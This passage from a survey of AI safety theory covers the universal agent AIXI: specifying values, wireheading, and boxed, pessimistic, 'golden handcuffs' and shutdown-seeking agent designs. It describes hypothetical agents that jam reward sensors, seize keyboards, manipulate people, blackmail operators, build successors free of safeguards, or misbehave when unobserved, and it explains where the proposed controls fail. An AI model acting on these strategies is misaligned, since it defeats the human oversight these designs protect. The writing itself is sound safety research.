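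The designers must also write the utility function before the agent has a model, which is a harder problem. Hibbard proposes giving the agent specifications to match against its model later. For the goal "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the designers could supply a name, an address and photographs, and the agent would look for the part of its model that fits them. In the three-bit world the specification is "the variable that is not observed", which fits only $r$. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard assumes that a matching method exists, and accepts that designers cannot write such a utility function for an environment they know nothing about.

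### Finding people inside a program

Hibbard's models are networks of variables, and his agent uses one at a time. AIXI uses every program that fits its history. A version of his method for AIXI would give a policy $\pi$ the value

$$V(\pi) = \sum_q w_q\,u(q, z_q^\pi)$$

where $w_q$ is the current probability of program $q$, and $z_q^\pi$ is the record of its internal states if the agent follows $\pi$. The function $u$ must therefore be able to read any program at all.

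The programs have no labelled humans in them. One might store John Smith as a list of atomic positions. Another might compute the whole world in a compressed form in which no section of memory represents him. AIXI's prior gives more weight to shorter programs, whether or not a person could read them.

The designers might try to write a detector that reports whether a program represents any people. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, rules out a general test for this or any other property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, a program might carry out a long calculation and then simulate a village of people only if the calculation ends. A perfect detector would reveal whether the calculation ends, and no program can do that for every calculation.

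This obstacle may be less serious than it sounds, because an agent with a finite horizon could run the program up to the horizon and ignore any village that hadn't appeared by then. But the detector would still need a definition of a villager. Two programs might print identical percepts, one by simulating a conversation in full and the other by looking up the answers in an enormous table. Even an oracle that answered every question about the programs' behaviour couldn't determine which of them contains a person.

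An approximate detector would be risky, because AIXI would choose whatever actions made the detector report the best results. If the detector sometimes classified a puppet as a happy person, and puppets were easier to make, AIXI would make puppets. This could happen even if AIXI's model of the world were perfectly accurate.

### When the model changes

A specification that works for one model may stop making sense when the agent finds a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist in a model. Its example is an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined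 objects, which would leave its goal without a definite meaning.

De Blanc's remedy is to translate the new model into the old one. If $U$ scores states of the old model, and $\phi$ maps each new state to an old one, then $U(\phi(s))$ scores a new state $s$. When a new state has no exact counterpart, $\phi$ gives probabilities for several old states. De Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make each translated model match the other's behaviour and observations as closely as possible.

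He tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four cells and whose goal is to stand in the rightmost one. The agent then learns that there are five cells. A search program found the translation in the second column below. The last column shows what would happen if the goal had been the third cell instead.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Score if the goal was old cell 4 | Score if the goal was old cell 3 |
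|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives, since the agent still goes to the right-hand end. With the other goal, it would go to the fourth cell. That is correct if the designers wanted it one step from the right-hand wall, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left. These were the same place in the four-cell model, so the designers never had to distinguish them, and the old goal doesn't specify which they meant. A translation can therefore preserve the model's structure and still send the agent to the wrong cell.

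De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. He also notes that AIXI avoids the problem, because it values percepts and the set of possible percepts never changes. An AIXI that valued the contents of its models would lose this advantage. Its prior contains every computable ontology, so the designers would have to translate its utility function into all of them before turning it on.

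### Asking the people in the model

Even a perfect method for finding people wouldn't determine what the AI should do for them. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard cites evidence from psychology that people can't accurately write down their own values. He compares the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than programs that followed experts' rules. Perhaps a machine could learn values in the same way. But learning them accurately takes a powerful AI, which is safe only if it already has them.

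Hibbard's solution is to build two agents. The first agent only learns. It watches people talk to a large number of safe, human-level AI systems, then builds and reports the most probable model of everything it has seen. It doesn't predict the effects of its report, so it has no reason to distort the report. The second agent acts in the world and uses this model to work out its utility function.

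To score a possible future, the acting agent shows it to a simulated copy of each person and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. Its utility is

$$u = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D} f(u_d)$$

where $D$ is an explicit list of people, $u_d$ is the rating from the copy of person $d$, and $f$ is a curve that gives more weight to improvements for those with low ratings.

The copies come from the time when the learning agent made its report. If the acting agent used people's future opinions, it could raise its score by changing their minds to make them easier to please. The list of people is also fixed, because the agent could otherwise create new people who were satisfied with anything. Hibbard suggests updating both periodically to keep up with changing values and new births, but warns that this brings its own risks.

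He offers no proof that the design avoids all unintended behaviour, but he argues that it won't cause human extinction, because every sane person would rate extinction almost as low as possible. This is reassuring only if the copies understand what they see. Each copy explores a future for a short time through simulated sights and sounds, and the acting agent searches for futures that get high ratings. It might find a future that looks wonderful on a short visit, or one containing something that persuades the copies to answer 1. The design also assumes that the learning agent's model has a part that the designers can question as "John Smith".

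### Learning the utility function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. As a LessWrong discussion, *value learners and wireheading*, explains, it has a probability for each candidate function and rules for updating these from its history. It chooses the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid \text{past}, a)\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

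where $h$ runs over complete histories. For every possible future, the agent asks which utility functions the evidence would then support, and scores the future by their weighted average.

An agent like this can have a good reason to ask questions. Suppose a robot cook thinks a guest is equally likely to want soup or salad, and its utility is 1 if the guest gets the right dish. Its soup comes out well 99% of the time and its salad only 60%. It could also talk the guest into asking for soup. The value of doing so depends on $P(u\mid h)$, the rule that links evidence to utility functions:

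| Plan | If any request counts as evidence | If only free requests count |
|---|---|---|
| Make soup without asking | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Ask, then make that dish | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Talk the guest into soup, then make it | 0.99 | 0.495 |

Under the careless rule, the cook does best by manipulating the guest. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when agents that learn their values have a motive to influence what they learn, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has none. The stricter rule also removes the motive, but its designers would need a definition of a free request that stays correct in every history the agent could bring about.

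Dewey states in his abstract that his agents can learn any utility function so long as people provide "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". Most of the difficulty is in providing this. Once the designers have written $P(u\mid h)$, the inner sum in Dewey's formula depends only on $h$. A value learner is therefore an agent with one fixed utility function over histories, which the designers have specified indirectly. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which $P(u\mid h)$ always gives a probability of 1 to "maximise the total reward".

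Labelled examples don't avoid this difficulty. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares discusses open problems in learning values from such data. If every example labelled "good" shows both a healthy patient and a medical report confirming it, the labels fit a goal of healthy patients and a goal of favourable reports equally well. The agent then has to choose between the goals using its prior, which may give more weight to the one that is simpler to describe.

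### Rewards as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) keeps the reward signal, but its agent treats each reward as evidence about the true utility function $u^*$, which it is trying to learn. A judge looks at the state of the world $s$ and issues a reward of $u^*(s)$. If the agent has tampered with its sensor, it may receive a different number $r$.

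The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ predicts what will happen, including the number the sensor will report. $C$ gives the probability of each possible utility function. The agent scores an action $a$ by averaging over the states, rewards and utility functions that might turn out to be the real ones:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

With this change alone, the agent would still tamper with its sensor, just as AIXI would. After a reward of $r$ in state $s$, the only utility functions left are those that give $s$ a score of $r$, so the agent's expected utility is $r$.

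Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions for which $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$, for every reward and every state the action might lead to. The reward the agent predicts from the sensor must match the reward it would expect from an honest judge. Suppose a game can end in position X or position Y, and the agent gives X a 70% chance of being a win and Y a 30% chance. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0.

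| Action | Chance that the sensor reports 1 ($B$) | Chance that the judge awards 1 ($C$) | Value without the rule | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach X | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Reach Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Reach X and jam the sensor at 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | No |

Without the rule, the agent jams the sensor. With it, the agent plays for X. Everitt and Hutter prove that for permitted actions the value reduces to

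$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The reported reward no longer appears in what the agent maximizes, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Everitt and Hutter relate the rule to Armstrong's principle of conservation of expected ethics, which requires that an action not shift the agent's beliefs about the right utility function in a direction the agent can predict. The agent can still learn from what it observes, just as deciding to look in a fridge shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

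This improves on writing a rule against tampering because the designers don't have to list the forbidden actions or find out from the agent's internal states whether its sensor is working. They only have to compare two probabilities. A broken sensor that reported 1 at random 70% of the time would pass this test in position X, but the agent has no reason to break its sensor in this way, and Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor never fails by accident.

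Everitt and Hutter's analysis covers a single action and a single reward. Over a longer life, an agent that maximised utility under its latest beliefs would have a slightly different goal in every cycle. The designers must also supply $C(u)$, a prior over utility functions that agrees with $B$ whenever the sensor is accurate, and they leave open how to do this reliably. For AIXI, the candidate utility functions would be functions of the internal states of arbitrary programs. Rewards would help to choose among them, but the prior would have to give the right one a reasonable weight.

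### Which utility functions AIXI can have

Several people had suggested versions of AIXI with other goals, but in December 2025 Wyeth and Hutter appear to have been the first to rigorously define optimal policies for a general class of utility functions. They did this partly because they expected AIXI to seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards it received. They wanted a design that let users specify the utility function.

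Their theorem guarantees that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function over histories. A utility function is continuous if the gap between the best and worst scores still possible shrinks to zero as the history gets longer. Discounted reward has this property, as does any discounted sum of bounded scores, so Hibbard's utilities fit the framework.

Some natural goals aren't continuous. Suppose the agent gets a score of $1-1/t$ if it first presses a button in cycle $t$, and 0 if it never does. Pressing in cycle 100 gives 0.99 and pressing in cycle 1,000 gives 0.999. Waiting one more cycle before pressing always raises the score, but waiting forever gives 0, so no policy is optimal. The goal "humanity never dies out", with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, isn't continuous either, because extinction could follow any finite history. The designers could instead add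 up a discounted score for each year in which humanity survives, but the distant future would then count for very little.

AIXI's missing probability, which comes from programs that stop producing output, also forces a choice. If it represents death, the designers must give a score to every history that ends. If it represents ignorance, the Choquet integral gives an unfinished history $x$ the lowest score of any possible continuation:

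$$\underline{u}(x)=\inf_{\omega\text{ continues }x}u(\omega)$$

For ordinary discounted reward, the two readings agree if zero is a possible reward. Otherwise, they can disagree about Wyeth and Hutter's dangerous environment, in which action 2 gives a reward of 2 instead of 1 but may end the interaction before the reward arrives.

| Reading | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
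| Ignorance, lowest possible reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, lowest possible reward 1 | 1 | 4/3 |

In the last row, the agent assumes that it will get at least 1 in every missing cycle, so it takes the dangerous action.

The readings also differ on whether it can ever be good for a history to end. Under the death reading, designers could give a high score to an agent that stops before it does any harm. Under the ignorance reading, an unfinished history never scores higher than any of its continuations, so the agent could not treat an early end as the better outcome. The advantage of the ignorance reading is that a machine can approximate its values from below whenever it can do so for the utility function. AIXItl needs such values, which the death reading doesn't always provide, for instance when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies the ignorance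 reading's pessimism, and they leave open whether there is a better rule.

Their result lets us give AIXI a goal, but that goal is still a function of actions and percepts. If the goal depends only on percepts, the agent will use a delusion box as readily as before.

### What a complete friendly goal would contain

A friendly utility function for AIXI would have to turn every possible history into a number. To do that for the sake of people in the outside world, it would need at least:

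1. a definition of a person, and of whatever else matters, that applies to the internal states of any program;
2. a rule for programs in which nothing fits the definition, or several things do;
3. a way to score each person's situation and combine the scores, including those of people who disagree or aren't yet born;
4. a rule for what counts as evidence, if the agent is to learn any of this, that still works when the agent can influence the evidence;
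5. a score for histories that end, and a weight for the distant future.

The designers would also have to choose a universal machine, since the same utility function can recommend different actions under different priors.

Some writers think the third item is impossible. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points to theorems in ethics about objectives that can't be reduced to one another. These theorems appear to show that no formal definition of a good outcome can satisfy all of our strong moral intuitions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Organisms evolved many separate ways of telling good from bad, at different times and for different situations, and the paper argues that no single utility function could replace them.

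These arguments count against a perfect summary of human values, but they don't show that every utility function would be disastrous. A goal could be friendly without settling every moral dilemma. However, AIXI takes any improvement in its expected score, however small. If its utility function measured health and left out freedom, AIXI would lock everyone up if that made them healthier by one part in a billion. An imperfect goal would therefore have to include everything that people couldn't bear to lose, even if its weights were inexact.

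## Agent designs that limit what a universal learner will do

Nobody knows how to write a complete friendly goal for AIXI, so Hutter, Michael Cohen and others have looked for designs that don't require anyone to define a person or write down what people value. Their agents learn from ordinary rewards and can consider as wide a range of hypotheses as AIXI does, but they plan in a way that makes drastic actions not worth taking.

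### A locked room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent writes text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent acts in episodes and tries to maximize only the rewards in the current one. The operator can press a button to leave, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for any remaining steps.

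AIXI has a reason to seize the keyboard because it would collect the rewards afterwards. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Even a plan certain to take over the world would add nothing to its total reward.

BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, separate from the operator, who sometimes chooses all the actions in an episode. The mentor is more likely to take over when the agent expects to gain more information from it. In other episodes, the agent plans with its single most probable model of the world. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of the mentor taking over shrinks towards zero, and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, for example by proposing cancer treatments the mentor would never have thought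 of, but they have not proved this.

### The memory cell

The agent also has to believe that its rewards are final when the door opens. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell. One hypothesis is that the reward is the number the operator typed, and another is that it is whatever number the cell ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both fit all the data. An agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change the cell.

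Cohen and colleagues discourage such beliefs with a prior that penalises memory. A hypothesis may use unlimited memory between episodes but only $\ell$ cells during one, and its prior weight includes a factor of $\beta^\ell$, with $0 < \beta < 1$. If rewards depend only on the room, the hypothesis can wait until the episode is over to simulate the outside world. If they depend on later events outside, it has to compute those events before it can output the rewards, which should take extra cells.

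Suppose modelling the room takes 1,000 cells and modelling the outside events takes 20 more. With $\beta = 1/2$, the hypothesis that models both gets about a million times less weight than the one that models only the room. With $\beta = 1/100$, it gets $10^{40}$ times less. The safety theorem concerns "benign" models, in which an episode's rewards don't depend on anything the agent's actions in that episode cause outside the room. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that the agent plans only with benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1.

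The proof's weakest point is its assumption that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true environment does. As evidence for this assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard of learning programs and found that, among those with above-median scores, memory use grew with the size of the environment. That supports the general idea that modelling more things takes more memory. But a harmful model has to be accurate only about the actions the agent takes. Nobody has shown that it can't save memory by being wrong about all the other actions and use that memory to model the outside world.

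A harsher penalty also makes the agent slower to learn. The true environment uses memory too, so the penalty lowers its prior weight, and the bound on how much help the agent needs from the mentor is inversely proportional to that weight. In the example with $\beta = 1/100$, the penalty multiplies the weight by $10^{-2000}$, which makes the bound useless in practice.

The theorem doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the mentor can teach the agent early on that opening the door ends the rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible but not part of the proof.

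BoMAI is useful only for producing text that an operator can judge before leaving the room. It can't run a factory or be rewarded, within the same episode, for how its advice turns out. It also has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider such deception fixable because, when a proposal turns out to be faulty, a better informed team can go in with a new proposal and ask the agent for the best argument against it. This works only if nobody has already acted on a convincing but disastrous proposal.

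Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause harm outside unless it got a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat. They reply that the agent would need the operator's help to carry out the threat, so the operator could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving.

### Planning for the worst credible case

An agent that works outside a sealed room needs some other reason for restraint. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that assumes the worst among the hypotheses it finds credible. It lists its models of the world from most to least probable, stopping when their total probability exceeds a chosen number $\beta$, which has nothing to do with BoMAI's memory penalty. It then follows the policy

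$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V_\nu^\pi$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the list and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$. In other words, it judges each policy by its worst result in any model on the list, and picks the policy whose worst result is best.

Suppose an agent has three models. In the keyboard model, its reward is whatever number arrives from a keyboard. In the operator model, the reward reflects how satisfied the operators are. In the precedent model, rewards continue as before until something unprecedented happens, and are 0 forever after that. The numbers are invented:

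| Plan | Keyboard model (80%) | Operator model (15%) | Precedent model (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the keyboard | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.815 |
| Try a new method | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Work as usual | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

AIXI maximises the average reward across its models, so it seizes the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.5$ does the same, because the keyboard model alone fills its list. With $\beta = 0.9$ it also considers the operator model. Seizing the keyboard is then worth only 0.1 in the worst case, so the agent tries the new method, which is worth 0.8. With $\beta = 0.97$ it considers all three models and works as usual.

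Cohen and Hutter similarly argue that pessimism might prevent reward seizure. AIXI would gain from testing whether the keyboard model was true, while a pessimistic agent that still found the operator model credible would expect no benefit from the test. They present this only informally and warn that reassuring arguments need more rigour than worrying ones.

Because such an agent avoids experiments, it too has a mentor. At every step it picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If its own value is 0.7, the mentor's is 0.9, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the mentor has a 10% chance of acting. The agent always lets the mentor act if every plan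 has a worst-case value of 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring tends to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened:

$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause }E)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Here $\mu_E$ is a model that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever, and $w(\mu_E)$ is its prior probability. Until $E$ happens, no evidence can favour the true environment over $\mu_E$. The true environment's probability is unlikely to ever fall far below its starting value, so with $\beta$ close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ stays on the list. Any plan that immediately causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or defers, whether or not its designers described $E$ or even thought of it.

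The theorem assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that a program within the agent's computing limits could recognise $E$ from the history. To conclude that a disaster probably won't happen, we also have to assume that the mentor won't cause it.

That last assumption is harder to satisfy than it looks. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only 1/2. They prove that, whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer testing the coin for bias will therefore eventually become 99% sure that it is biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause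 this event itself, so the mentor usually makes the decisive flip after the agent has brought the count close to the threshold, much as a careful driver might crash if handed the wheel halfway round a bend.

### How much pessimism is enough

The main drawback of this design is that $\beta$ may have to be extremely close to 1. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the true environment starts with a much higher probability. But this doesn't make $\mu_E$ any more probable relative to the true environment. If describing $E$ makes the program 100 bits longer, and the prior depends on length, $\mu_E$ stays about $10^{30}$ times less probable than the true environment until $E$ happens. Keeping the risk below 1% would then require $\beta$ to be within about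 $10^{-32}$ of 1.

Cohen and Hutter expect a pessimistic agent to outperform a human mentor because people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit them. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid a complicated disaster might have to ignore most of these patterns, because it would also consider far less probable explanations. They also cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which always assuming the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

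### Golden handcuffs

Wyeth's 2026 defence of AIXI mentioned a forthcoming safety scheme called golden handcuffs, which Ebtekar and Cohen published in April 2026 in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent averages over all its hypotheses, as AIXI does, but some of them allow rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number, even though the true rewards are between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain from changing its behaviour and a great deal to lose.

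Suppose $L$ is 999 and the agent earns 0.9 per step. A new scheme would either raise this to 1 or lead to a reward of −999 forever. The scheme is worthwhile only if the chance of that disaster is below 1 in 10,000.

A mentor takes over whenever the value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or lower. With $L$ at 999, this happens if the agent assigns at least a 0.2% probability to getting −999 forever whatever it does. To learn, the agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, which is 1% at step one million.

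The agent's caution depends on how novel its situation is. Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and stops at the present moment. For example, a short program could be "stop the first time the agent opens the control panel". The prior includes a hypothesis that rewards drop to $-L$ forever when that program stops, and no past experience counts against it. The shorter the program, the more weight this hypothesis has.

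Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that recognises event $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own policy never causes $E$ before a mentor does. This is stronger than the earlier theorem because it holds with certainty, and the required $L$ doesn't depend on how complicated the true environment is.

They also prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. The expected number of steps, out of the first $T$, on which the agent falls short by more than a fixed margin grows no faster than roughly $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 when $T$ is a million. But the bound also contains large constants. With $L = 999$, a single mentor and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound gives no useful limit until after more than $10^{25}$ steps, though the agent might learn much faster.

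### What the handcuffs cost

Every extra bit in $K(E)$ doubles the $L$ that the theorem requires, and a large $L$ makes the agent depend on its mentors for longer. "Rewards collapse at step 1,000" is also a simple hypothesis, so the agent has to defer early on even if nothing unusual is happening. How long this lasts follows from another part of Ebtekar and Cohen's result. Suppose recognising $E$ takes $d$ bits more than recognising the trivial event "the agent acts". If $L$ is just large enough for the theorem to cover $E$, a mentor must choose every action until step $t$ satisfies

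$$t\,(\log_2(t+1))^2>2^d$$

| Extra bits needed to recognise $E$ | Actions that mentors must choose first |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 6,500 |
| 40 | About 1.2 billion |
| 100 | About $1.7\times10^{26}$ |

Forty bits is only five typed characters, and at one action per second the mentors would need 38 years. A program that recognised a real catastrophe from the agent's history would almost certainly be longer than forty bits.

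The designers may not need such a program if the catastrophe can't happen without some simpler new event, such as the first use of a particular tool. If the mentors are short programs, a short test can also recognise any action that none of them would take. That test doesn't help with human mentors, who are the most likely choice but are not short programs.

The agent can't tell good novelty from bad. If a short program can recognise the cure for a disease and no mentor can produce the cure, the agent won't produce it either. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors, provided someone can verify that they are safe. They acknowledge that their agent is incomputable and that only experiments can show whether a useful balance between caution and performance exists.

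As with the pessimistic agent, the assumption most likely to fail is that the mentors are safe, because they inherit whatever situation the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop even after taking over the original agent. The theorem rules this out only if a short enough program can recognise the step that creates the successor.

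### An agent that wants to stop

Ebtekar and Cohen note that they could also keep all rewards between 0 and 1 and count each missing reward as $-L$ when an environment program stops producing percepts. The agent would then treat an end to its percepts as the worst possible outcome. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* considers an agent for which an end to percepts is the best possible outcome.

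The paper treats AIXI's missing probability as its chance of dying, and gives dying a value of 0. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so the weights of all future cycles add up to 10. An agent that receives a reward of 0.8 per cycle then values staying alive at 8. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, it receives −0.2 per cycle, and staying alive is worth −2, less than the 0 for dying. Subtracting slightly more than 1 would ensure that the agent always prefers death, because with exactly 1, an agent that expected an original reward of 1 in every cycle would be indifferent between living and dying.

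The paper proves that an agent with only negative rewards will kill itself if it knows its environment and can take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. It tentatively proposes using this behavior as a "tripwire", a safeguard that goes off when an AI becomes dangerous. Designers normally have to specify what sets off a tripwire, and a clever agent might find a way around it. An agent that wanted to die would have its own reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence.

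Until it finds a way to die, the agent still prefers a reward of −0.2 to one of −0.9, so it can do useful work. The difficulty is deciding how hard dying should be. If an off switch is within easy reach, the agent will press it immediately and do no work. If dying is hard, the agent may harm people, for instance by threatening its operators until they destroy it. If they might restart it later, it also has a reason to make that impossible. The paper acknowledges that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a relatively safe way to die is a significant design challenge.

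The assumption that the agent knows its environment is the hardest to meet. AIXI has never experienced its own death, so its beliefs about what would kill it depend heavily on its prior. Each time it survives an attempt to kill itself, it becomes less confident that the same method will work. It might eventually stop trying and go back to maximising its rewards, with all its abilities intact. The tripwire also fails if the agent treats missing probability as ignorance instead of death.

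*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) discusses a related idea in philosophy, which is to give an AI the goal of shutting down. The paper contrasts this with goal alignment, which tries to give an AI a goal that matches our own. A goal of shutting down is far easier to state than a complete account of human values, but people could use the agent only until it found a way to reach that goal.

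## When the agent is part of the world it models

The safety designs above, like AIXI itself, treat the agent and its environment as two separate machines that exchange messages. A real agent would be a computer inside its environment. People could damage its processor, rewrite its code or run a copy of it. AI safety researchers call such an agent embedded, and many doubt that AIXI is a good model of one.

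### What crosses the boundary

AIXI interacts with its environment only by sending actions and receiving percepts. The environment programs in AIXI's equation compute percepts from actions, but they don't compute the actions, which come from the "max" operators. When AIXI plans for cycle 500, it assumes that it will then take the best available action, whatever has happened to its hardware. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. Critics call this assumed separation between agent and environment Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world.

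AIXI's hypotheses also don't include AIXI itself. In an April 2002 mailing-list post, Hutter wrote that he assumed only that the environment follows a computable probability distribution. No program can compute AIXI's actions, so this assumption fails if the environment contains a second AIXI, or anything that depends on the inner workings of the first.

AIXItl is computable, so it could exist as a physical object in a large enough universe. It would give off heat and need a power supply, but its definition still separates the agent from its environment, as AIXI's does. It can't simulate itself either, because it uses about $2^l$ times as many steps per cycle as it allows any candidate program.

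### The anvil

In the standard example, engineers install AIXI in a robot, reward it for scientific discoveries and let it design its own experiments. AIXI then drops an anvil on its own processor to find out what would happen. Its plan covers the percepts that might follow the impact and assumes that it will still be able to choose actions in response.

AIXI has some hypotheses in which the percepts end, since some environment programs stop printing and the missing probability can stand for death. Critics at MIRI doubted that AIXI would take these seriously in time, because it has never seen its percepts end and "the percepts end when the anvil lands" takes extra bits to write down. If that hypothesis takes 20 more bits than the rival hypothesis that nothing much will change, it is about a million times less probable. An agent with 1,000 units of future reward at stake would then expect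 to lose about 0.001 units by dropping the anvil, and would drop it for any information worth more than that.

AIXI specialists replied that the agent doesn't need a special concept of death. It can consider the ordinary computable hypothesis that it will see a black screen and receive the lowest possible reward forever, which would be just as bad. An AIXI that knows nothing about anvils may make the fatal mistake, but so may any learner, and small children survive partly because adults watch them. One reader imagined an AIXI that runs on several linked machines in different places. Whenever something crushes one of them, the agent loses a camera and an arm, so it can learn that falling weights harm it. Someone who discussed the problem with Hutter reported that he doesn't expect it to matter in practice, because an agent with a camera would form a model of its hardware by watching itself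 act.

These replies show that AIXI could learn to avoid most anvils, but it might not apply the lesson in a new situation. It might expect to go on affecting the world in some other way after its body was destroyed, perhaps lifting heavier objects without the limits of a clumsy arm. Trainers could punish it for approaching a cliff, but it might notice that the punishment depends on someone reaching for a button, and approach the cliff when nobody was there.

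The environment can also damage an agent less obviously than by crushing its processor, by altering its memory. AIXI plans from a perfect record of its history, but a real agent's memory is part of the environment. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) shows that when the environment can alter an agent's memory, only truly random behaviour is optimal in some environments.

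### A game against a copy

In 2003 Yudkowsky told the AGI mailing list that AIXItl would fail a challenge he had in mind, which was a prisoner's dilemma against its own clone. He said the challenge was fair and physically possible, success depended only on reward, and it called for a kind of reasoning AIXItl could not do. Before Yudkowsky described it, Shane Legg guessed that it involved unprovable statements like Gödel's. Yudkowsky replied that AIXItl would probably beat people at spotting those, because it could learn from its rewards how the examiner decided which statements were true.

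In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With these invented rewards, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does:

| AIXItl's move | Reward if the copy cooperates | Reward if the copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Two exact copies with the same history will make the same move, so each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A person who knew this might cooperate. AIXItl can't work out what the copy will do by simulating it. If it expects the copy to cooperate with probability $p$ regardless of its own move, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $1+2p$. It therefore defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1.

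AIXI could still learn to cooperate, though. Each environment program reads the agent's action before it prints the percept, so a very short program can describe another player who always makes the same move as the agent. If AIXI assigns a probability above 3/4 to the moves matching, it expects more reward from cooperating. In a repeated game, evidence that the moves match can build up. Rounds in which both players defect fit the hypothesis that the other player always defects equally well, but one round in which both cooperate rules out that hypothesis. Repeated play therefore helps the defenders of AIXI, and the challenge is most serious when there is only one round and no earlier evidence about the copy.

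### Games that training can't fix

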